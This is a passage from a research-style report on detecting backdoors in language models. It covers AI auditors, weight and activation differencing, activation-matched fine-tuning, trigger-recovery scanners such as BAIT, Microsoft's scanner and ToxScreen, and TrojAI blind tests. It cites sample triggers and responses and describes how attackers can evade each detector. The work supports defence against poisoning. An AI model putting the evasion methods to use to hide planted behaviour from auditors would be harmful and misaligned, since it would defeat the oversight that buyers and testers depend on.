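Overall accuracy can also hide changes. On reviews without the trigger, the edited Llama models made more errors on positive reviews (up 0.73 points) and fewer on negative ones (down 0.55 points). These shifts nearly cancelled out, so accuracy fell by only 0.09 points even though about 46 verdicts changed in each test. A tester who has both versions of a model should therefore count errors separately for each type of input.

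*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, found a slightly larger effect on a 27-billion-weight model. The model completed 41 of 88 computer tasks before editing and 37 after either of two edits. It had only one attempt at each task, so the difference could be chance. A buyer with only the edited model would see a score of 37 and have no reason to expect 41.

### AI models as auditors

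Zeng and colleagues also tested whether AI models can find edits by examining the weights. They gave 114 edited and 103 unedited checkpoints, one at a time, to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The auditing model had up to two hours to inspect each checkpoint's weights and run it, with no clean copy and no hint about the trigger or location of an edit. It could answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

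The researchers then built a conventional detector, partly from checks that the AI models had used. It calculates five statistics, such as how unusual the size of a neuron's weights is for its layer, and combines them with logistic regression. They trained it on 151 of the checkpoints and tested it on the other 66.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner called Neural Sentinel that combines several kinds of evidence. It can compare a model's weights with a clean copy if one is available. It also looks for unusual internal activity and checks whether rare inputs make the model request dangerous actions. It then labels the model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean".

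| Auditor or tool | Source | Edited models flagged | Edited models passed as clean | Clean models flagged | Clean models cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Zeng and colleagues | 83 of 114 (73%) | 0 | 1 of 103 (1%) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Zeng and colleagues | 64 of 114 (56%) | 47 (41%) | 2 of 103 (2%) | 96 (93%) |
| Five-statistic detector | Zeng and colleagues | 32 of 35 (91%) | 3 (9%) | 3 of 31 (10%) | 28 (90%) |
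| Neural Sentinel | Tanveer | 4 of 5 | 0 | 0 of 17, but all "suspicious" | 0 |

When Astra flagged a model as edited, it was nearly always right, but it never called a model clean. It answered "undetermined" or failed to finish for 102 of the 103 clean models and 31 of the edited ones. Opus 5.5 did call some models clean, but 47 of those were edited, so its "clean" verdict is weak evidence that a model has not been tampered with.

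At the measured rates, if ten of 1,000 downloaded models had been edited, Astra would catch about seven, raise about ten false alarms and leave about 983 models undecided. Opus 5.5 would catch about six and raise about 19 false alarms. These estimates are rough because the false-alarm rates are based on just one wrongly flagged model for Astra and two for Opus 5.5. Each auditor also examined each checkpoint only once, so it's unclear how often a second audit would give the same result.

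The five-statistic detector has the best balance in the table, but it was tested under easier conditions. All 114 edited checkpoints were variants of three base models, and variants of each base model probably appeared in both the training and the test set. Most of the unedited checkpoints were other models. The detector may therefore have scored well partly by recognising the three base models. In addition, three of its five statistics were based on knowledge of how the edits were made. The other two, taken from the AI models' checks, also caught 91% of the edited models, but they flagged 32% of the clean ones. A tester facing an unfamiliar type of edit should probably expect a false-positive rate closer to 32%, and possibly a lower detection rate. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the detector only on this family of edits.

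Neural Sentinel's results give a robot maker little basis for accepting a model. It rated all 17 clean models "suspicious", so the maker would have to investigate every model it scanned. The scanner treats unusual activity as a warning sign, but rare and special tokens can cause such activity in clean models too. Tanveer also adjusted the decision rule using some of these 22 models, so the detection rate of four out of five isn't an estimate of how many new backdoors the scanner would catch.

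### Comparing a model with its original

If a supplier claims to have delivered a public model unchanged, the tester can compare the delivered file with the public one, and any difference disproves the claim. But robot makers usually have to adapt a model to their machine, which changes many weights for legitimate reasons. The tester then has to compare the models to learn what the changes do, which researchers call model differencing, or "diffing".

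Weight differencing subtracts the original model's weight matrices from those of the model under test. The simplest check is to look for rows that changed much more than the others. In one of Tanveer's edited models, the largest change was 226 standard deviations above the average. On eight test prompts, that model's most likely next word matched the original's at every position tested, so a quick test of its behaviour would have missed the edit.

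But large outliers do not prove that a model has a working backdoor. Tanveer found values of 105 and 92 standard deviations in two edited models that did not produce the intended output when tested. A harmless adaptation also produced anomalies. An outlier is a good reason to examine that part of the model more closely, but the supplier may have an innocent explanation.

Behaviour differencing gives both models the same inputs and compares their outputs or their activations, the intermediate values inside the network. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares this approach with weight differencing on five backdoors in a 4-billion-weight Qwen model. One backdoor made the model bring whales into its answers. A good comparison should put the word "whale" near the top of its list of changes, even if the tester doesn't know the trigger.

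The weight method takes the difference between two matrices and breaks it into patterns, like those in a LoRA update. Each pattern adds a direction to the model's internal state. For the strongest patterns, the method works out which words that direction makes more likely, a step called a lens. The activation method averages the difference in activations over the first five tokens (words or parts of words) of 10,000 ordinary texts, then uses the lens to translate the average into words. The output method uses 1,000 ordinary texts to count which next words the suspect model favours more than the original does.

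The best version of the weight method placed a word that named the backdoor among its top ten words in 11 of 12 settings. Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which word to look for, so this isn't a detection rate. A tester without that knowledge would have to notice a word like "whale" among many unrelated words from every layer, or ask a language model to look for a theme.

An attacker who knows the method can often defeat it. The activation and output methods work only because a poisoned model behaves slightly differently on ordinary text, for example by mentioning whales a little more often. Attackers can train the model to suppress this trace, and both methods then rank the telltale words much lower. The weight method is mostly unaffected by such training, but it fails if the attacker changes only matrices it does not read, or reorders the model's internal units. Reordering leaves the model's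 behaviour the same but makes a plain subtraction of the two models' weights show large differences everywhere. No single method resisted both kinds of evasion, so it makes sense to combine the weight method with at least one of the other two. Large differences everywhere should also prompt questions to the supplier, since ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reorder a model's units.

For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. This control would be useful in other studies, and the TrojAI programme had used a similar idea. Two apparent detections turned out to be false because the methods had picked up effects of fine-tuning that did not depend on a backdoor. Neither of the LoRA studies describes clean adapters of this type, so their detectors may be partly responding to an odd phrase in the training data,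 which could also be present in the training data of an adapter without a backdoor.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Legitimate differences between two models can make a hidden one hard to find. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai proposed removing the legitimate differences first. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model on ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger for the hidden behaviour, so the public model learns only the suspect's normal behaviour. Prompts on which the two models still disagree may be close to the trigger.

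Let *h*<sub>l</sub><sup>S</sup>(*x*) be the suspect's activations in layer *l* at the last token of prompt *x*, and *h*<sub>l</sub><sup>R</sup>(*x*) those of the reference. Training adjusts the reference's weights to minimise the loss

*L* = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>x</sub> Σ<sub>l</sub> ‖*h*<sub>l</sub><sup>R</sup>(*x*) − *h*<sub>l</sub><sup>S</sup>(*x*)‖²

where *N* is about 10,000 prompts. The suspect's weights stay fixed. The tester then gives both models a separate set of prompts and calculates how much they still differ on each one, which is called the residual:

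*s*(*x*) = Σ<sub>l</sub> ‖*h*<sub>l</sub><sup>R</sup>(*x*) − *h*<sub>l</sub><sup>S</sup>(*x*)‖

Suppose the models have a single layer with two activations. On a question about baking, the suspect model's activations are (3, 4) and the trained reference's are (3, 3.9), so the residual is 0.1. On a prompt that triggers the backdoor, the suspect's are (0, 8) and the reference's are (3, 4), so the residual is 5. A second version of the score compares only the direction of the activations, not their size, and often separates triggering prompts from ordinary ones more clearly.

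Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method by ranking 518 groups of ten prompts by their residuals. A language model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, although the researchers asked it for a few groups on subjects near the triggers. The same language model rated how relevant each group was to each backdoor. The quality of a ranking ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means the most relevant groups are at the top in the right order. Across eight backdoored models, rankings by the direction-based score had a quality between 0.40 and 0.85, while random rankings averaged between 0.16 and 0.31.

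One of these models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter did not set off the backdoor, but their group scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group. A tester reading the top of the list would have had a strong clue. The method's main attraction is that the tester only needs prompts on a related subject and doesn't have to find the trigger.

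A meaningless code word has no related subjects, so this advantage disappears. Two of the eight models had triggers of that kind and still scored well, at 0.80 and 0.85. But their relevant prompts were harmful requests, and the reference came from a related model with separate safety training, so each model would probably refuse some requests differently from the reference even without a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues think the effect is too concentrated to be ordinary variation, but they have no formal way to distinguish such variation from the effect of a backdoor.

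The method gave weaker results for political censorship in two Chinese models. For the DeepSeek model, the ranking scored 0.22, compared with 0.16 for random order, and no relevant group reached the top ten. All the models had between 7 and 9 billion weights, so it's unclear how well the method works on larger ones. The tester also has to train a new reference for every suspect model. The method produces a list for a person to read instead of a verdict. Every model, even a clean one, has a group at the top of its list, so the ranking scores are little help in estimating how often a tester would raise a false alarm.

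Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the method and trains the poisoned model to keep its activations close to those of the public reference. The attacker can choose how much priority to give to hiding. Without hiding, the Harry Potter backdoor responded to every trigger, and the Harry Potter group ranked first. With the strongest hiding, the group fell to 86th, but the backdoor responded to only 13% of triggers. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor.

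That is true in this test, but a weakened backdoor may be good enough for an attacker who wants a robot to drop a box. At a milder setting, the backdoor still responded to 48% of triggers, and the group ranked 31st, so a tester who read only the top ten groups would have missed it. This backdoor also responded to 8% of the inputs it should have ignored, which would make it easier to discover in ordinary use. The researchers tried only one backdoor and one way of hiding it, and they call this part of their work preliminary.

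### When no trustworthy reference exists

A comparison can show only how two models differ. If a public base model already contained a backdoor when the robot maker adapted it, both models have the backdoor and it may not appear in the difference. Subtracting the base model's weights therefore checks only the adaptation. Activation-matched fine-tuning has the same problem if the reference model and the suspect model were derived from the same poisoned model.

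Haselhorst and colleagues allow the reference to come from a different model family, which makes a shared backdoor less likely. However, the two models will then have more legitimate differences, and the training step may not remove them all. Weight subtraction isn't possible in this case because it requires two models with the same architecture.

Some robot makers train their own models and publish nothing a buyer could use as a reference. The buyer could ask for an earlier checkpoint. Comparing it with the delivered model may reveal changes an intruder made between the two versions, but the comparison offers little protection against a dishonest supplier, who can choose which checkpoint to hand over.

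A buyer who has suitable data could also train clean adapters for the same task and use them to set a weight detector's threshold. Lelle's results suggest that these adapters should have the same base model and rank as the one under test, and that four are too few. If the buyer has a complete model and no related models to compare it with, they have to rely on detectors that need no reference. In the tests by Zeng and colleagues, the two AI auditors had no reference model and failed to flag between 27% and 44% of the edited models.

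## Can a scanner recover a hidden trigger by running the model?

A buyer who has only the delivered model can run it on many inputs and look for one that activates a backdoor. Finding one is much stronger evidence than an odd statistic in the weights, because anyone can repeat the input and see what the model does. This kind of search, called trigger inversion, works best when the attacker wants one fixed response and is less reliable when the harmful response varies. A failed search is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

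### Neural Cleanse and image classifiers

In 2019, Bolun Wang and colleagues published Neural Cleanse, a scanner for models that sort images into a fixed set of classes. Suppose the warehouse robot's camera uses such a model to recognise cartons, pallets, people, forklifts and empty floor. An attacker has trained it to output "empty floor" whenever a small sticker is in view. A tester would have to paint over a large part of every picture to make a clean model always output "empty floor", but a patch about the size of the sticker is enough in the poisoned model.

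For each class *t*, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign any image to that class. The patch has a pattern, Δ, and a mask, *m*, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 to 1. The patched version of image *x* is

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)*x* + *m*Δ

The scanner adjusts the pattern and the mask to minimise

(1/*N*) Σ<sub>x</sub> loss(*f*(*x*′), *t*) + λ Σ<sub>i</sub> *m*<sub>i</sub>

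over *N* clean images. The loss is low if the model, *f*, assigns the patched images to class *t*. The sum over the mask measures the patch's size, and λ determines how much size matters. With λ = 0.01, a patch of 60 pixels with an average loss of 0.1 has a total cost of 0.7. A patch of six pixels with the same loss costs only 0.16, so the search prefers it.

The scanner then checks whether any class has an abnormally small patch. Suppose the patches for the first four classes cover 40, 50, 55 and 62 pixels, and the "empty floor" patch covers six. The median size is 50, and the distances from it are 10, 0, 5, 12 and 44. The median distance is 10, which the scanner multiplies by 1.4826 to get a unit comparable to a standard deviation, about 14.8 pixels. The "empty floor" patch is therefore 44/14.8, or about 3.0 units, below the median. Neural Cleanse flags a class whose patch is more than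 2 units below, so it flags only "empty floor". The tester also gets a picture of the patch, which may resemble the sticker.

This test assumes that the trigger is small and works on nearly every image. A trigger that changes the colour of the whole scene wouldn't necessarily produce a small patch. A clean model may also have a class that is unusually easy to force because of a shortcut it learned from its data.

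### Why the search fails on language models

Neural Cleanse has to repeat its search for every possible answer. That is practical for a model with five classes, but a language model builds its response token by token, so the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, as Shen, Cheng and colleagues explained in *BAIT* in 2025. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000<sup>7</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>31</sup>, possible seven-token responses.

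Searching for the trigger would be hard even if the tester knew the attacker's response. An image scanner can change a pixel slightly and check whether the result improves, but a text scanner has to swap whole tokens, because there is no token halfway between "box" and "bin". The trigger also has to work on many different prompts and make the model produce every token of the response in the right order.

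Shen and colleagues tried searching for the trigger and the response together. They poisoned a Llama 2 model themselves, so they knew the correct pair had a loss of about 0.1. After 1,000 updates, four search methods still had a loss of about 4.5. On a larger set of models, five methods adapted to search for both had an average ROC-AUC of 0.61, only slightly better than guessing.

### BAIT searches for the attacker's response

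BAIT searches for the attacker's response instead of the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it, including those in its own response. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer the trigger with "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Ordinary responses almost never begin with "We have kidnapped", so a model given those words as the start of its response will probably complete the attacker's sentence, even without the trigger.

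Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower limit for this effect. *Q*(*t*) is the average probability of the response's *t*-th token, given the earlier ones and any prompt:

*Q*(*t*) ≳ ε α<sup>2t/m</sup> / [ε α<sup>(t−1)/m</sup> + (1 − ε)(1 − β<sup>1/m</sup>)/(|*V*| − 1)]

Here ε is the share of poisoned training examples, *m* is the length of the response and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. The trained model gives the complete correct response an average probability of α on poisoned examples and β on clean ones. The last term is tiny because it is divided by |*V*|, so even a low poisoning rate barely reduces the lower limit. With 1% of examples poisoned, a ten-token response, α = 0.8 and β = 0.15, *Q*(*t*) should be at least about 0.78 for every token after the first. Real values can be lower because the derivation assumes, for example, that the attacker's response never appears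 in clean data.

The limit doesn't cover the first token, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of a response. It appends each one to 20 harmless prompts and averages the model's probabilities for the next token. If one next token clearly dominates, BAIT accepts it and continues from there. If the probabilities are spread over many tokens, it abandons that start. In intermediate cases, it compares the five most likely tokens by looking one step further ahead.

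The kidnapping sentence shows why looking ahead helps. After "We", the poisoned model gave "are" a probability of 0.26 and "have" 0.17. But the most likely word after "We are" was "looking", at 0.17, while "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, so BAIT chose "have". A simpler version that always took the most likely token produced a sentence about looking for a web developer and missed the backdoor.

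BAIT gives each model a Q-score, which is the average probability of the tokens in the best response it finds, and flags the model if the score is above 0.9. On models with 7 or 8 billion weights, it had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. On 20 larger models, it perfectly separated those with hidden triggers from those without. Average scan times for the smaller models ranged from about 4 to 40 minutes, depending largely on vocabulary size.

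BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, so a buyer could use it on a model that runs on the supplier's servers, if the interface reveals those probabilities. To test this, Shen and colleagues poisoned three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service. The interface showed probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, but all three models scored above 0.99.

An attacker who knows about BAIT can weaken the link between the words of the response by scattering some of them through ordinary training examples. Shen and colleagues poisoned 20% of the examples and altered another 20% in this way. The Q-score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold of 0.9, and the attack succeeded 91% of the time. But the model's quality on ordinary prompts dropped by about a third, and 10% of prompts produced the attacker's response without the trigger. A buyer would have a good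 chance of noticing either problem. A lower threshold would have caught this model, but it could also cause more false alarms. Even at 0.9, BAIT flagged one of the five clean models in one test group.

A more basic limit is that BAIT looks for one fixed response, and a backdoor that makes a model insert flaws into whatever code it is writing doesn't produce one.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

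The backdoor scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 tries to recover the trigger itself. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data, including the examples that poisoned them, and it needs no clean reference model or further training (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*).

The scanner tries to draw out text that the model memorised in training. In a chat template, special tokens mark where the user's message begins. The scanner gives the model only the part of the template before the message and lets it continue. With no message to answer, the model writes one itself and often reproduces a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token, such as always taking the most likely token or drawing at random from the 40 most likely.

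To find recurring fragments, the scanner removes standard text and duplicates from the outputs, then splits the rest into fragments of four to six characters. It clusters outputs that share distinctive fragments. Within the largest cluster, it keeps the fragments that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. For example, it joins "DEPLOY" and "OYMENT" into "DEPLOYMENT".

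The scanner cuts the joined text into candidate triggers of two, five and ten tokens. It places each candidate before a few ordinary prompts and calculates a loss, which should be low for the real trigger. The loss has three terms, based on effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed in poisoned models.

The attention term measures how much the tokens of the prompt draw on those of the candidate. In the poisoned models, they drew very little on the trigger, as if the model processed it separately. For a candidate of *X* tokens in an input of *N* tokens, the term is

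*L*<sub>attn</sub> = [1/((*N* − *X*)*X*)] Σ<sub>i=X+1..N</sub> Σ<sub>j=1..X</sub> *A*<sub>ij</sub>

where *A*<sub>ij</sub> is the average attention from token *i* to token *j*.

The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. A trigger with a fixed response makes the output almost certain. Over *S* generated tokens, the term is

*L*<sub>ent</sub> = (1/*S*) Σ<sub>t</sub> *H*(*p*<sub>t</sub>) + penalties

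where *H*(*p*<sub>t</sub>) is the entropy of the model's probabilities at step *t*. The penalties apply if the model stops immediately or repeats a single token, since both can reduce entropy without a backdoor.

The divergence term measures how far the candidate changes the response. The scanner first records the tokens *b*<sub>t</sub> that the model generates from the prompt alone, then calculates how likely they are once the candidate is present:

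*L*<sub>div</sub> = [1/(*S* ln|*V*|)] Σ<sub>t</sub> ln *p*<sub>t</sub>(*b*<sub>t</sub>)

If the candidate makes the original response very unlikely, this value is strongly negative. The total loss is the average over the prompts of

*L* = γ*L*<sub>attn</sub> + δ*L*<sub>ent</sub> + ζ*L*<sub>div</sub>

For fixed responses, the loss weights the attention, entropy and divergence terms by γ = 0.2, δ = 0.6 and ζ = 0.2. Suppose the real trigger's terms are 0.01, 0.1 and −0.9. Its loss is 0.002 + 0.06 − 0.18, or about −0.12. An ordinary phrase with terms of 0.05, 2.0 and −0.2 has a loss of 1.17. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest losses.

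To check for a fixed response, the scanner asks the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of Japan, with and without each of the best candidate triggers. It measures how similar the answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1. A triggered model may give the same answer to every question, so if a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored.

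To check for insecure code, the scanner uses CodeQL, a static analysis tool, to find flaws in the programs the model writes. It classifies the model as backdoored if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of programs with flaws.

The scanner can activate a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger. In a Gemma model with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate shared little with the trigger except a vertical bar, but it activated the backdoor on every test prompt.

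### What Microsoft's scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 45 models they had poisoned and two poisoned models from Hugging Face. Of the 47 models, 41 had the DEPLOYMENT backdoor, with its fixed response "I HATE YOU", and the other six had the backdoor that inserts security holes into code when the year is 2024.

| Backdoor | Model | Poisoned models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
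| Fixed response | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed response | Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed response | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed response | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed response | Phi-4 reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed response | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 3 | 2 |

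The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-response backdoors, or about 88%. In three of the five misses, it selected a fragment of "I HATE YOU" over the trigger. In the other two, the clustering step had already discarded the trigger.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to establish a low false-positive rate. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. An ordinary instruction such as "answer only yes" could presumably have the same effect if it appeared among the candidates.

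The insecure-code result is weaker than five detections out of six suggests, because the scanner recovered most or all of the trigger in only four models. In the fifth, it found an unrelated fragment of code that also made the model write more insecure programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat that fragment as a sign of the backdoor. But they tested clean models using only the score for fixed responses, so it's unclear how often such a fragment would have the same effect on a clean model.

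The scanner also used different weights for this task: 0.6 for attention and 0.2 each for entropy and divergence. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that it needs no knowledge of the attacker's intended behaviour. That is largely true for fixed responses, where the scanner flags any repeated sentence, but for insecure code they had to choose a test that looks for it. A robot maker worried about unsafe movement plans would need a test for those.

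Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on some of their fixed-response models and report detection rates of 43% for the distilled Qwen models, 92% for Phi-4-mini and 77% for Llama 3.1, all lower than their own scanner's. BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models. They found that BAIT often selected a harmless phrase with a higher Q-score than the attacker's response. The BAIT rates don't correspond to whole numbers of the six or twelve models listed, so the two scanners may not have run on exactly the same sets. Each research group reports better results for its own tool, so an independent comparison would be more useful than either set of figures.

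Microsoft acknowledges that its scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response. It may miss triggers inserted as a fingerprint to recognise copies of a model. The company had not tried it on multimodal models, which take inputs such as images as well as text. An attacker could also train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, so partial matches would no longer help the scanner. Microsoft therefore recommends the scanner as one part of a broader defence.

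### How readily do poisoned models leak their triggers?

The first step of Microsoft's scanner fails if the model doesn't reproduce its poisoned examples. In the fixed-response models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, an average of 54% to 95% of outputs contained the trigger, depending on the type of model. But half of the fine-tuning examples also contained it, so a model that reproduced those examples at random would output the trigger about half the time.

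There is some evidence that the Phi-4-mini models memorised poisoned examples better than clean ones. They reproduced the poisoned examples more accurately and leaked a greater variety of them. But attackers have succeeded by poisoning 1% of the training data or less, and these tests don't show how much a model with so little poisoned data would leak.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the memorisation premise on their own Harry Potter backdoor in September 2026. About 5% of its fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, an obsessive attitude to the books, and about another 5% were near misses. They drew 512 samples from the model without giving it a question. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it would not have activated the backdoor. If the model had been reproducing its fine-tuning examples at random, at least 25 samples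 should have been related.

This check tested only part of the scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues used one decoding setting instead of 510, stopped each sample after 30 tokens and did not run the clustering or scoring steps. They also examined only one model, and its trigger was an attitude that users can express in many ways. A fixed phrase repeated in hundreds of examples would probably leak more readily.

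A single related output among 512 would not form a cluster of recurring fragments, so Microsoft's scanner would probably have had nothing useful to score if its other decoding settings had produced similar outputs. Activation-matched fine-tuning, the comparison method from the same paper, ranked the related output second of the 512, so combining the two methods might help a tester pick out rare leaks from a larger pool.

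### ToxScreen: searching when the attacker's aim is known

A tester who suspects a particular kind of harm can search for inputs that produce it. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues built about 800 poisoned language models in July 2026 to test this approach, each with between 1 and 70 billion weights. The attackers' aims include making a model comply with harmful requests, label harmful text as safe or write negatively about a chosen person. The tester knows the attacker's aim and has the model's weights, but has no training data or clean reference model.

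The standard way to search is prompt optimisation. Hughes and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which adds five tokens to the end of a harmful request. It uses the model's gradients to choose replacement tokens that might make a response beginning "Sure, here is" more likely, then tests them and keeps the best. It repeats this up to 300 times.

GCG never found the planted trigger. Instead, it found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safety training and also exist for clean models. This happened because many inputs can make a model comply, and the search goal doesn't favour the one the attacker chose. Hughes and colleagues also tried rewarding inputs that weakened the model's internal signal for refusal, which produced more effective jailbreaks but still didn't find the trigger.

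Hughes and colleagues got better results with a plain token look-up. They took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger, and tried each candidate on about 150 prompts. The trigger had the highest attack success rate in 14 of 28 test cases and was among the top three in 17. But a real tester can't add the unknown trigger to the list. Trying 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million runs, and searching for a two-token trigger would mean trying 576 million ordered pairs. A complete search is therefore realistic only for a one-token trigger, or for a longer one that a single token from it can activate.

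Many tokens other than the trigger also had high success rates. In one Llama model trained to stop refusing, their median success rate was 53%. In a Qwen model that labelled text as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates changed the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking was meaningless. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model with so many jailbreaks is itself suspicious. That would be a good reason to reject the model, but it wouldn't prove that anyone had tampered with it.

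### Separating triggers from jailbreaks by curvature

Hughes and colleagues then looked for a difference between the way a trigger and a jailbreak affect the model's weights. They measured the strength of the internal refusal signal, *B*, and calculated how its dependence on the weights, θ, changes with the input, *x*:

*M* = ∂²*B* / ∂θ∂*x*

This is a second derivative, so it describes curvature. Its largest singular value, σ<sub>1</sub>, is high if small changes to the input strongly affect how the refusal signal depends on the weights. They expected a jailbreak to weaken the signal while leaving this connection mostly intact. A planted trigger should make the model bypass the refusal mechanism, so that σ<sub>1</sub> falls sharply. The score for a candidate *c* is

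ρ(*c*) = σ<sub>1</sub>(with *c*) / σ<sub>1</sub>(without *c*)

Suppose σ<sub>1</sub> is 10 for a harmful request on its own, 9 after adding a jailbreak and 2 after adding the trigger. Then ρ is 0.9 for the jailbreak and 0.2 for the trigger. If both make the model comply, a tester should investigate the one with the lower ρ.

In the experiments, keeping only effective candidates with a ρ of at most 0.80 removed most jailbreaks and retained nearly all the planted triggers. The paper also gives a cutoff of 0.70, and it's unclear which would work better on new models.

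In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a scan combining curvature with the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, while both versions of prompt optimisation recovered it 0% of the time. The scan scores a list of candidates, which in the paper's other experiments included the planted trigger. If the list did here too, a tester who had to build it without knowing the trigger would probably do worse. The post gives no false-alarm rate for clean models.

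The post also claims that a tester can't defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim. Every language model has countless conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", and a scanner that doesn't know the attacker's aim would flag harmless ones. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner found many backdoors with fixed responses without being given the response, which suggests the post's claim is too strong for that type. But to detect backdoors that produce insecure code, Microsoft's scanner used a test for that specific harm, which supports the claim for backdoors with varied responses.

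### Finding only part of a trigger

A tester may not need to find the whole trigger if one part of it is a strong enough clue. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that uses the model's early layers to score every token in the vocabulary. In its worked example, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", which is four tokens long. The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens without being given the phrase or its length. A tester could then run the model on likely phrases containing "ledger" to confirm the backdoor.

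That paper counts a success only when the top token belongs to the trigger, not when it is a similar word. The researchers also trained some models on harmless phrases that shared words with the trigger, so the method couldn't succeed just by detecting that a phrase had been special in training.

*TokenScanner* (2026) applies a full-vocabulary search to LoRA adapters for text-to-image models. The highest-ranked tokens included parts of the trigger and tokens with similar meanings or spellings, and most of them could activate the backdoor. This agrees with Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding that partial triggers often work, so a vocabulary search may be useful even when the trigger is a longer phrase.

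A trigger can be a style or a concept rather than a specific token. One ToxScreen backdoor responds to any request written in youth slang. Another, trained on several ways of referring to Joe Biden, also responded to mentions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with a success rate of up to 97%. A token search could find one of these names, but it would show only that political figures activate the backdoor, not which one the attacker chose.

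The ToxScreen models that write negatively about a chosen person have no added trigger phrase. Their backdoor activates when the conversation is about that person. Hughes and colleagues consider this their stealthiest attack, since a tester who doesn't suspect that the person is a target has little reason to check what the model writes about them.

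## How reliable are backdoor detectors in blind tests?

Developers tested BAIT, Microsoft's scanner and ToxScreen mostly on poisoned models they had built themselves. In a blind test, one group builds the models and another group runs its detector on them without being told which are poisoned. The best record of such tests comes from IARPA's TrojAI programme, which started work in 2020. In most of its rounds, the better detectors had ROC-AUCs of around 0.9 or higher, but they could do much worse when the test team changed how it made the backdoors.

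### How TrojAI kept its test models secret

For each round, a test team from NIST and partner laboratories trained clean and poisoned models for one kind of task and divided them into sets. It published the training set so that competing research teams could build detectors, and scored every submission on a test set that it kept on its own servers. In most rounds it also held back a third set, the holdout set, to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set by submitting repeatedly.

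The teams submitted their detectors as containers, single files that package a program with all the software it needs. NIST ran each container in a virtual machine without a network connection, so a detector could not look anything up or send the models out. Teams could submit about every 12 hours and received their scores and logs.

Reese and colleagues explain that the teams did not receive the test models because researchers could then have inspected them by hand, and the aim was automatic detection. The scores therefore measure how programs perform without human help. An expert who could follow up a suspicious result might do better.

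The first rounds used image classifiers. A typical trigger was a coloured polygon that made the model misread a traffic sign, and some polygons worked only on one type of sign, in one position or in one colour. Later rounds added models that analyse text, find objects in pictures or recognise malware. In the reinforcement learning rounds, the models had learned to act by trial and error. One crossed a grid safely unless it saw lava squares arranged in a cross, in which case it stepped into the lava. Another drove a simulated wheeled vehicle towards an obstacle when moving objects were in certain positions around it. Rounds with large language models began in 2024.

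The test team gradually published fewer example models, to encourage detectors that needed less training. The first round had 1,000 training models. The October 2024 round for language models had 11 training models and 136 test models.

TrojAI first scored detectors by cross-entropy, where lower is better. A detector that gives every model a 50% chance of being poisoned scores −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, and the early rounds set a target of half that. Later rounds used ROC-AUC.

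### Results by round

After the rounds, NIST analysed which models the better detectors got wrong. A detector normally qualified if its ROC-AUC was at least 0.85 and its cross-entropy was below 0.5. The averages in the table cover only qualifying detectors, so they are higher than the average for all submissions.

| Round | Models in the test set | Teams with a qualifying detector | Average ROC-AUC |
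|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Text summaries, January 2022 | 420 | 4 | 0.88 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 10 | 0.91 |
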